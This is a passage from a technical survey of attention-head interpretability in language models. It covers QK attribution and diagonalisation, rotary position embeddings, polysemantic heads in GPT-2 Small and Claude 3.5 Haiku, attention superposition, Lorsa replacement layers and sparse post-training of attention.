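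Ablations support the labels. Liu and Deng removed each specialist on the prompt that activates it most and compared the effect with removing an ordinary feature of similar length at the same position. In every layer tested, removing the specialist changed the chosen head's attention pattern more in at least 93% of pairs, typically about 100 times as much. Removing a key hub had a larger effect than removing its matched feature in at least 88% of pairs, although the average attention from later tokens changed by only about 0.001.

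Liu and Deng also conclude that features take part in attention most strongly in the middle layers, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their measure averages each query feature's scores over all key features, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. They use this point to explain why the averages for Llama are negative in nearly every layer, but it applies equally to the positive peak in the middle layers of the Gemma models.

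The simulated competition is also far from the one on a real prompt, where only a small fraction of the features is active, each with its own strength, and the model normalises the whole stream together rather than one feature at a time. If an SAE splits one concept into two features, each gets only part of the score and may miss the threshold. The method therefore takes little compute to find feature pairs worth testing, but QK attribution is needed to show which pairs mattered on a given prompt.

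### QK diagonalisation

A head with 16,000 possible query features and 16,000 possible key features has 256 million possible pairs. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn features for which almost none of these pairs interact. In QK diagonalisation, they train one encoder on a head's queries and another on its keys, and let each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same number. The sum of these interactions, after a softmax, has to reproduce the head's attention pattern.

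The approach only partly worked. With one direction on each side of a pair, the researchers struggled to match the patterns using far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match. Adding more features didn't help, because the extra ones stayed dead or cancelled each other out. The induction features were often more interesting than plain copying, with examples for surnames, syllables that start with C or K, and directions in space.

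Jermyn and colleagues suspect that single directions are too narrow and have moved to features with several dimensions. Two other results are consistent with this. The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt needed at least two independent matches. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), on the sparse replacement layer Lorsa, reports that performance dropped as the researchers gave Lorsa's heads fewer QK dimensions, especially below the number in the original heads. They reduced each head's OV circuit to one dimension but kept the QK circuits at full size. Replacement layers of this general kind have since become available in public tools. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features as well as transcoders.

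### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, where it is part of $x_i$ and $x_j$ like everything else. Most newer models, including Llama, Gemma and Pythia, use rotary position embeddings instead. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score depends on the distance $\Delta = i - j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R(\Delta)\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

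The rotation $R(\Delta)$ turns different pairs of dimensions at different speeds. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) explains that the fast pairs make a score sensitive to distance, while the slow ones preserve a match between tokens that are far apart. Suppose a query feature and a key feature match perfectly in one pair of dimensions and contribute 1 to the score at distance 0. If the pair turns by 1 radian per token, the contribution at distance 3 is cos 3 ≈ −0.99. If the pair turns by 0.01 radians per token, the contribution is still about 0.54 at distance 100.

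Two features in such a model therefore have no single interaction strength. This is manageable on a given prompt, because the distance is known and $R(\Delta)$ is another fixed matrix in the product. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without rotations, but expect the basic idea to carry over to attention with them. The problem is greater for methods that use only the weights. Liu and Deng's derivation contains no rotation, although all three of their models use one. Franco and colleagues added rotations to their small model and found that singular vectors could still align with features.

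How much the omission matters depends on the head. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the rotated matrix into the plain $W_{QK}$ and a part that changes with distance, $P(\Delta) = W_Q^\top [R(\Delta) - I]\, W_K$. The measure $\rho$ compares their sizes, averaged over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of distances (1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length):

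$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\|P(\Delta)\|^2}{\|W_{QK}\|^2}$$

A head with $\rho = 0$ gives the same score at all of these distances. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads that behaved more like induction heads had lower $\rho$, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. This makes sense because an induction head has to match content at any distance. But in Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads were spread across the 30% of heads with the lowest $\rho$, so a low $\rho$ is not nearly enough to identify an induction head.

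Researchers could use $\rho$ to choose heads where ignoring the rotation is likely to do the least harm. But $\rho$ describes the whole matrix, and the features that matter on a particular prompt may lie in the dimensions that rotate fastest.

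## Working out what a mid-layer head does across ordinary text

Patching and attribution show what a head does on the prompts a researcher has chosen, which may be only a small part of what it does overall. Kamath and colleagues label each head by its role on the prompt being studied, but warn that they don't generally expect it to have only that role elsewhere. For example, head 7.9 in GPT-2 Small is an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit. But when Kissane and colleagues inspected the features most closely tied to it, the main group involved phrases for reasoning and justification, such as "just because" and "we believe".

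Working out a head's broader role usually takes four steps:

1. Collect the features that the head writes most strongly and the passages in which it attends most strongly.
2. Propose a role that would explain them.
3. Test the role on controlled prompts, where it predicts what the head will attend to or how the head will affect the output.
4. Return to ordinary text and check how much of the head's behaviour the role explains.

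For many open models, much of the first step is already done. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced public dashboards for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Users can browse a head's attention on example texts, or rank a model's heads by measures such as the induction score, which is a head's average attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

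Ranking heads by induction score can miss some in the middle layers, because the score only compares tokens. Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku often match literal tokens, while mid-layer ones match more loosely. Some match words across languages, and others match the first item of one list with the first item of another. This looser matching can happen entirely in the QK circuit. One head matches "gleam" with "dream", but it copies the line break it attends to, just as a literal induction head would.

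### The survey of GPT-2 Small

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues carried out the first two steps for all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They used weight-based head attribution to pick each head's top ten SAE features, and an annotator looked for common themes among them.

| Top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
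| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

An estimated 90% or so of heads are polysemantic if that includes every head outside the first row. The estimate falls to 85% if the eight heads with minor exceptions are classified as having a single role.

The survey identified several already known heads, which suggests that the method finds roles that heads actually play. For example, all the top features of head 4.11 were consistent with a previous token head, as Wang and colleagues had classified it. But in layers 5 and 6, the features revealed only two of the three known induction heads.

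Kissane and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound. Ten related features are only weak evidence that a head has a single role, because a second role may appear further down the list. One clearly unrelated feature is enough to count against a single role.

However, the 90% estimate assumes that the annotator can tell which features are related. All ten features of head 5.10 raise the logits of words that suit the current context, but some of the contexts are unrelated. The annotator labelled the head polysemantic, although the researchers accept that it could be a general "context" head with one role. If many heads labelled polysemantic have only one role, the estimate is too high. Poor features could also inflate it, because an annotator who can't interpret a feature, a common problem in layer 8, can't see what it has in common with the others.

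The ranking is also only a rough guide to what a head does, because it uses the SAE's weights rather than the head's actual contributions. It favours features that come mainly from one head, so it misses behaviours shared between heads.

A more recent survey, Oskin's *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), classified all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by where they attended as the model read passages from novels, without using features. The 12 categories included the previous token, the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and content words at least 65 tokens back. Oskin excluded attention to "sinks", such as the token that marks the start of the text. Sinks receive about 60% of all attention, but heads pass on little information from them. For the median head, the largest category accounted for only 23% of the remaining attention, and just one head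 came close to fitting a single category.

This doesn't show that the other 1,023 heads have several roles, because most of the categories describe positions rather than meanings. A head that always attends from a pronoun to the name it stands for would fall into different categories depending on how far back the name was. The result also depends on how finely the categories are divided. When Oskin merged the 12 categories into four families, 191 heads fitted one family almost perfectly.

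### Head 10.2 and its two tasks

Kissane and colleagues checked one of their polysemantic heads without using SAEs. The top features of head 10.2 suggested two unrelated behaviours, copying a digit from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and predicting the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. The researchers wrote prompts for each task, ablated every head in layer 10 in turn, and measured the change in the model's loss. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

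The experiment confirms that the head contributes to both tasks. However, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation shows that a head is important without showing which function it serves. The evidence that this head does two different things comes from the features.

Ablation alone can make a head with one role look polysemantic. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) counts a head as polysemantic if ablating it has a large enough effect on how an image model distinguishes two or more properties, such as colour and shape. Under a similar rule, a previous token head in a language model would probably count as polysemantic because many tasks depend on word order, even if the head did the same thing in all of them.

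*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identified heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 that were involved in different linguistic problems and language pairs. The paper suggests that these heads' outputs share a component that is useful for several tasks, in which case each head may have a single role that is useful across tasks.

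### Long and short prefixes

GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that seem redundant, including 5.1 and 5.5 in the same layer. The top features of head 5.1 were active when the latest two or more tokens repeated an earlier sequence, as in "A B C … A B", where the head attends to C. Kissane and colleagues call this long-prefix induction. Head 5.5, by contrast, seemed to need only one matching token.

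The test used random token sequences with repeated prefixes of different lengths. With one matching token, head 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3, while head 5.5 already scored about 0.7. With longer prefixes, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7, and head 5.5's rose much less sharply.

Next, they took examples of long-prefix induction from the training text and shortened the match to one token. In "A B C … A B", they replaced the second A with a random token. The current token is still B, so an ordinary induction head should still attend to C. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

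To see how the heads behave more generally, the researchers sampled ordinary text and selected the cases where either head attended strongly to some token. In these cases, head 5.1 mostly did long-prefix induction, and head 5.5 mostly matched a single token. This is stronger evidence than the features alone, because the researchers used the features only to form the hypothesis and tested it without them.

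Results for a larger model, Mistral-7B, suggest that the two types differ in degree. Oskin found 107 strong induction heads in this model, which gave the token after a one-token match at least three times as much attention as usual for that distance. For 101 of them, this preference grew by a factor of at least 1.5 with longer matches, though it grew far more in some heads than in others. In head 18.0, in the middle of the model's 32 layers, it rose from 21 times the usual attention with one matching token to 176 times with two.

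### Three roles that separate cleanly

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to follow the same steps for heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One was the early head that researchers first studied for its role in computing line width. On ordinary text, it also joins the two halves of split years and the pieces of split words.

A head that attends to three kinds of token may have fewer than three roles, because different tokens can produce similar activations inside it. The researchers therefore took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, separately to the queries, keys and outputs. They also labelled the pairs with simple rules, such as counting a pair as a year if the head attended from a three-digit number to a "1" immediately before it. The rules didn't use the PCA results, yet the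 three labels formed separate clusters in all three plots.

Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that this head is polysemantic, because the three behaviours also account for most of the examples they browsed. But they use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Behaviours may differ along directions that have no effect on attention, or only along directions missing from the plot.

Even this head behaves in one way the researchers can't explain. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the attention examples and QK attributions both suggested that the head joins the pieces of all these years. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Recognising a head's role from a few examples is therefore not enough to predict exactly when it will perform that role.

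### Answer selection

The second head is a mid-layer head that Kamath and colleagues had studied on multiple-choice questions, where it matches "correct answer" features. None of the passages in which it attends most strongly is a multiple-choice question. The attended tokens give only a vague idea of what the head does, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of mid-layer heads. PCA doesn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each form one continuous cloud.

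QK attributions showed the same pattern in a multiple-choice question, a text-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. The key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit copied the marked content in each case.

However, each example involved different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one general role, or many separate roles that follow the same template.

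To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers examined how the head's key matrix transforms feature directions. They compared the "correct answer" direction $d_a$ with every other feature direction $d_b$ after multiplying both by the key matrix:

$$\cos\left(W_K d_a,\; W_K d_b\right)$$

Two perpendicular feature directions can become identical when multiplied by the key matrix. Suppose the features are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the key matrix keeps only the first coordinate. Both features produce a key of 0.71, so the head can't distinguish them by their keys.

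Similarly, in the answer selection head, the features closest to the "correct answer" feature after the transformation mark relevant content in other contexts, even though they are nearly perpendicular to that feature in the residual stream. Query features show the same pattern. In the line-width head, however, the features closest to a year feature are all about years. This suggests that the answer selection head treats different kinds of relevance as the same, while the line-width head keeps its roles separate.

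Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer selection head has a single role. They are unsure partly because they examined only a handful of examples and haven't described the role precisely enough to test. With a more precise description, they or a language model could check every example in a dataset for cases that don't fit.

### Same-set suppression

The third head, also in the middle layers, attends mostly between places, along with some people and sports teams. The pattern was confusing at first because the head seemed not to attend between things that belonged together. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of to Modrić, who did.

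They tested this on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was somewhere else. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. If the head ignored which country the cities belonged to, this would happen about 20% of the time.

To find the mechanism, the researchers collected the head's query for each country and its key for each city in short, fixed phrases. They subtracted the average query and the average key and calculated cosine similarities:

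| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and foreign cities' keys | +0.01 |

A country and its cities have somewhat similar representations in the residual stream, and the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign of that similarity. This lowers the attention scores of the cities that belong to the country, so the softmax gives more of the attention to the foreign city, and the head doesn't need to detect that city directly.

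This is the head from the Zambian example, and the mechanism helps explain why it attended from "Ivory" to "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 for "Zambia". When the researchers tried the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, well above the weight for Zambia but far below the original. A mismatch between countries therefore explains only part of the attention from "Ivory".

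Other examples from ordinary text fit even less well. Some have nothing to do with places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what the head does with places but can't clearly separate it from the rest. The 98% result is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how much of the head's attention on ordinary text comes from it.

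### Showing that a head has one role or several

Luger and colleagues propose testing a polysemantic head directly by splitting it. For the line-width head, this would mean finding weights for three new heads, each performing one of the behaviours, and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output. They haven't done this yet. Success would show that the roles are separable parts of the computation, which clusters and ablations can only suggest.

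Counting the directions a head uses wouldn't show whether it is polysemantic, because a single role can involve many directions, as it may in the answer selection head.

Showing that a head has one role requires a description that evidence could prove wrong. "Copies relevant content" fits almost any example of copying, because people can usually find a reason the copied content was relevant. A useful description has to predict which tokens the head will attend to and which it will ignore. It should also account for most of the head's effect on ordinary text, including the weaker examples.

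The best evidence so far that a head has a main role is probably for a late head, 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. In the IOI circuit it is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) showed that on ordinary text, if the model is about to predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit, which usually helps. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. On IOI, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict it.

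To see how common copy suppression is, the researchers ablated the head on a large sample of web text and took the 5% of predictions where it had the greatest effect. These accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In a sample of these cases, 80% met their criteria for copy suppression.

They then removed everything except the proposed mechanism. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They replaced the rest with its average and compared the result with replacing the head's whole direct contribution to the logits:

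$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{D_{\text{all replaced}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the altered model's. If only copy suppression mattered, the score would be 100%. It was 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions where replacing the head's whole contribution did the most damage.

This is good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role, but not that it is the only one. The remaining 23% could come from other roles or from an inaccurate description of copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues can't say precisely when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

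The same test would be harder to run on most mid-layer heads. Head 10.7 affects the model's loss mainly through its direct contribution to the logits, so the researchers could leave out later layers when measuring its effect. To test an S-inhibition head, they would have to measure its effect through later heads and allow for self-repair.

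## When one behaviour is spread over several heads

A researcher can patch a head, read its features and check its role on ordinary text, and still misunderstand a behaviour that several heads produce together. Suppose a behaviour copies information from one token and ignores another. Head A gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the second, and head B does the opposite. If A writes a direction with a weight of 1 and B writes the same direction with a weight of −0.25, their combined attention is only on the first token:

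$$1 \cdot (0.8,\ 0.2) - 0.25 \cdot (0.2,\ 0.8) = (0.75,\ 0)$$

The next table gives the combined output when the information is at the first token, the second or both:

| Where the information is | Both heads | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Second token | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both tokens | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.00 |

B cancels what A picks up from the second token. This matters in two of the three cases, but when the information is only at the first token, ablating B raises the output slightly, so B looks unimportant or even harmful. B's attention pattern is also misleading, because B attends mostly to the token that the behaviour ignores.

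### The attention superposition hypothesis

According to the attention superposition hypothesis, an attention layer performs many small operations, each moving one kind of information between certain tokens. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* calls these operations attention units. If the hypothesis is right, a unit can be spread over several heads and share those heads with other units. A layer with 12 heads could then have far more than 12 units, just as a layer of neurons can represent more features than it has neurons.

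In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that this is possible. They constructed a case in which two heads held five attention units, and each unit's attention pattern was a weighted combination of the heads' patterns, as in the example above. The construction doesn't show that trained language models do the same.

A behaviour can also be spread over several heads without superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the term only when a layer spreads more computations over a set of heads than there are heads in the set. Three heads that together perform only one computation would not be in superposition. Patching one of them could still give misleading results, but each head would have only one role.

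### Giving each feature its own mixture of heads

Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model with multi-token transcoders. Unlike ordinary transcoders, these also move information between tokens:

1. An encoder computes how active each feature is at every position in the text.
2. Each feature has a learned weight for every head in the layer. The weighted sum of the heads' existing attention patterns becomes the feature's own pattern.
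3. This pattern carries the feature's activations from earlier positions to later ones.
4. A decoder turns the activations that arrive at each position into an output vector.

If $a_{f,j}$ is the activation of feature $f$ at position $j$, $\ell_{f,h}$ is its weight for head $h$ and $d_f$ is its output direction, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \ell_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij} \Big)\, a_{f,j}$$

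Training makes $y_i$ match the attention layer's output while keeping few features active. The weights $\ell_{f,h}$ can be negative and are the same on every prompt, unlike the head loadings in attribution graphs.

Many of the 100,000 features had clear attention patterns. One attended to items that broke a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads, and several of these heads often had nearly identical weights.

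To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

Redundant heads could explain part of the result. If two induction heads do the same job, single-head features need one copy for each head, while one mixture covers both. The comparison shows that mixtures describe the layer more compactly, but it does not show that each head in a mixture also has unrelated roles.

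Multi-token transcoders also take the model's attention patterns as given. They can show where information comes from and what it is, but not why the heads attended there.

### Features shared between layers

A behaviour could also be spread over heads in different layers. Jermyn and colleagues tested this with attention value SAEs, which are trained on the joined value vectors of several heads. They trained one SAE on layer 4 of the 18-layer model, one on layer 10 and one on both layers together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these contained the clearest induction heads.

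At the same normalised error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

A joint SAE needing fewer active features than two separate SAEs is weaker evidence that heads in layers 4 and 10 cooperate. Value vectors are computed from the residual stream, and much of what is in the stream at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. If the same 20 features were active in both layers, two separate SAEs would need 40 active features in total and a joint one only 20, even if the heads used the information for unrelated purposes.

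### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Both of these methods use the original heads' activity. Anthropic had also tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one, in which each head would be a single attention unit. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the researchers couldn't solve the problems they had training the wider layer. They still think the approach can probably work.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University and its collaborators trained a replacement of this kind in 2025, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). Each Lorsa head reads one number from each position, averages these numbers using its attention weights, and writes the result along one direction:

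$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\left(w^h_v \cdot x_j\right), \qquad y_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^h_i\, w^h_o$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ values write anything at a given position. Here $z$ is a single number, whereas an original head in Pythia-160M has a $z$ of 64 numbers. Training minimises the squared difference between $y_i$ and the original layer's output. The researchers replaced every attention layer of two models in this way:

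| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, relative to the original | 8 times | 8 times |

The Lorsa heads are not fully independent. To save parameters, they are arranged in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, and the heads in each group share the same query and key weights, and so the same attention pattern. Such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head whose output directions are rarely all active at once. The heads in a group often have related roles, but in some groups the researchers found no clear connection. In those groups, one attention pattern still serves several purposes, which is part of the problem Lorsa is meant to solve.

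The shared patterns also differ from the original heads' patterns. Fixing the query and key weights to the original heads' weights raised the share of variance that Lorsa missed from 11.3% to 12.4%. But the difference is small, so a low error is poor evidence that Lorsa's own patterns are the right ones.

### How interpretable Lorsa heads are

The study compared Lorsa heads with features from attention SAEs of the same size in Pythia-160M. GPT-4o described each head or feature, then used the description to predict how active it was and which earlier tokens contributed. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six of the 24 comparisons (two per layer), and the SAEs did in three. The other 15 showed no significant difference.

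Lorsa is therefore about as interpretable as an SAE by this measure. The main reason to use it is that each Lorsa head has a single attention pattern, while an SAE feature may combine contributions from several heads that attended to different tokens for different reasons.

The most detailed examples are in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, in layers 15 and 16 of 32. For the prompt "36+62=", six Lorsa heads carry the two numbers to the final position. Each responds to a range of numbers or to certain last digits:

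| Number | What the three heads respond to | Only number that fits all three |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27 to 43; ending in 4, 5 or 6; ending in 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| Second | 38 to 63; 55 to 99; ending in 2 | 62 |

Three heads together identify the numbers, but no single head identifies either one. The head for numbers ending in 2 behaves differently for other operations. In subtraction it responds when the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12. A Lorsa head's narrow role can therefore differ slightly from one kind of prompt to another.

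Most Lorsa heads are inactive, as are most features in the team's attention SAEs. Wang, Ge and colleagues, who linked dead SAE features to the low effective rank of attention outputs, have adapted their initialisation method to Lorsa. They divide the Lorsa heads equally among the original heads and initialise each group in the directions that its original head uses most. This could affect later estimates of how many Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads, because each would start training in directions taken from only one.

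### Are attention units really spread over several heads?

To find out which original heads each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M came from, the OpenMOSS team broke its output down into contributions from the original heads. They then counted how many of these were needed to reach 90% of the output:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
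| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

By this count, about half of the units are spread over several heads, with about 25% spread over exactly two and about 25% over three or more. These figures are from an appendix. The paper's main text gives the total as about 25%, which matches either group alone but not the two combined. The count also depends on the threshold. A unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 10% from another counts as spread over two.

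Anthropic is more cautious. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspect some units are spread over several heads but "have no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would like to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together. Another convincing case would be a unit hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to have a different role when strongly active.

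The disagreement is mostly about what counts as evidence. Lorsa is trained to use few active units, which favours merging heads that write the same thing. For example, one Lorsa head continues repeated phrases that contain "you", and its output comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. Both are induction heads, and a researcher could understand either one alone, so this unit isn't the kind of example that Luger and colleagues are looking for. They also exclude the heads that jointly compute line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because each is interpretable by itself.

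*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by Goodfire researchers in April 2026, provides some of the best causal evidence. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces that can extend across heads. On any given input, the model should need only a few pieces and should still work when any combination of the others is removed, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible.

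In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece are needed on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%), and they interact most strongly when the two positions are close together. Both have their largest weights in head 1.1, the layer's clearest previous token head, but also have substantial weights in other heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no distinguishable difference.

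This is good evidence that one behaviour is spread over several heads. The heads also take part in other behaviours. Head 1.1 gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and the same query piece interacts with a different key piece to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks. But head 1.1 is recognisable as a previous token head without the other heads, so this case doesn't meet Anthropic's standard either. The case also comes from an early layer of a very small model, and mid-layer heads in larger models may be different.

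The study also suggests that a model might spread a behaviour over several heads because together they could move more information from the previous token than one head could. The heads involved seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, which would allow this, but the researchers describe the evidence as weak.

### Behaviours that need many output directions

Multi-token transcoders, Lorsa and attention-output SAEs all give each unit a single output direction. This works well for a simple rule such as predicting "mind" after "keep … in". But a head that copies any token it attends to needs many directions. If its OV circuit has rank $r$, the matrix is a sum of $r$ simpler ones:

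$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} o_k\, v_k^\top$$

Each term reads one direction $v_k$ and writes one direction $o_k$, so Lorsa needs at least $r$ heads to reproduce the sum exactly. Lorsa does split copying into many units, including separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian text in Pythia-160M. Luger and colleagues think such behaviours might be better understood as single units. If they are right, Lorsa divides some behaviours that the original model performs as a whole.

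Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size for these units by grouping features that used similar mixtures of heads. Features with the same mixture share an attention pattern, so they differ only in what they move. Group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no clear boundary between the many small groups the researchers had expected for simple word-prediction rules and the few large ones they had expected for copying. The two-layer value SAE gave a similar result. There may therefore be no single correct number of output directions per unit.

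For their attention replacement layer, the same researchers worked out a penalty that could choose the number of directions separately for each unit. The penalty for a head is

$$\left( \|W_{QK}\|_* \, \|W_{OV}\|_* \right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose $\beta = 0.75$ and all singular values are 1. Two unrelated word-prediction rules, each with one query-key direction and one output direction, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 in separate heads but $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 2.8$ in the same head, so the penalty favours separating them. A copying behaviour with ten query-key directions and ten output directions has a penalty of $(10 \times 10)^{0.75} \approx 32$ in one head. Splitting it into ten heads with one output direction each would raise this to $10 \times 10^{0.75} \approx 56$, so the penalty favours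 keeping it together.

This is the desired result in both cases, but the researchers never got the replacement layer to train well enough to rely on it.

Finding the right unit may not be enough to understand it. Luger and colleagues suggest that most units might need only two to six dimensions, and researchers have interpreted spaces that small before. Other units, possibly including the answer selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, might need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head.

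### Complete replacement models

Because Lorsa replaces attention layers and transcoders replace MLP layers, researchers can combine them to describe a whole model. The OpenMOSS team first did this for a two-layer transformer and recovered the standard induction circuit. It has since built what it calls Complete Replacement Models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the public graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that use them. In these graphs, each Lorsa head is a node, and users can see which pairs of query and key features caused it to attend from one position to another.

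This combines units that can span several original heads with an explanation of why they attend where they do, which were previously separate. However, it explains Lorsa's attention, which may differ from the original model's. Like a transcoder, Lorsa is trained to match outputs, and it could do so in a different way. Luger and colleagues suggest trying existing methods on a few already-understood early heads, such as the line-width head.

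### Retraining the model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself instead of looking for a better description of it. They add a gate to every connection between a query position and a key position:

$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

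Each gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives the probability that it is open. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, which softmax attention cannot do because its weights are never exactly zero. Training starts from the original model's weights and minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss close to a chosen target. When the loss is above the target, the penalty on open gates automatically weakens relative to the loss.

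The researchers retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after retraining | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. In GPT-2, so few connections remain that an average head attends to nothing at most positions.

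The circuits were also smaller. On a prompt that repeats a sequence of letters, the researchers ranked heads by activation patching and kept the fewest that preserved 90% of the logit difference. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads. The retrained one needed nine, and these had clearer induction patterns. Across all the tasks they tested, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads.

Across ten attribution graphs for each version of GPT-2, the retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the influence along an edge between two features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the retrained model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

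It is less clear that the retrained model explains the original. There is some reason to expect similar mechanisms, since retraining starts from the original's weights and the new model was also trained to imitate the original's predictions. In the "large" example, features for "opposite" and "large" influenced the heads' keys, which broadly agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found in an ordinary model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

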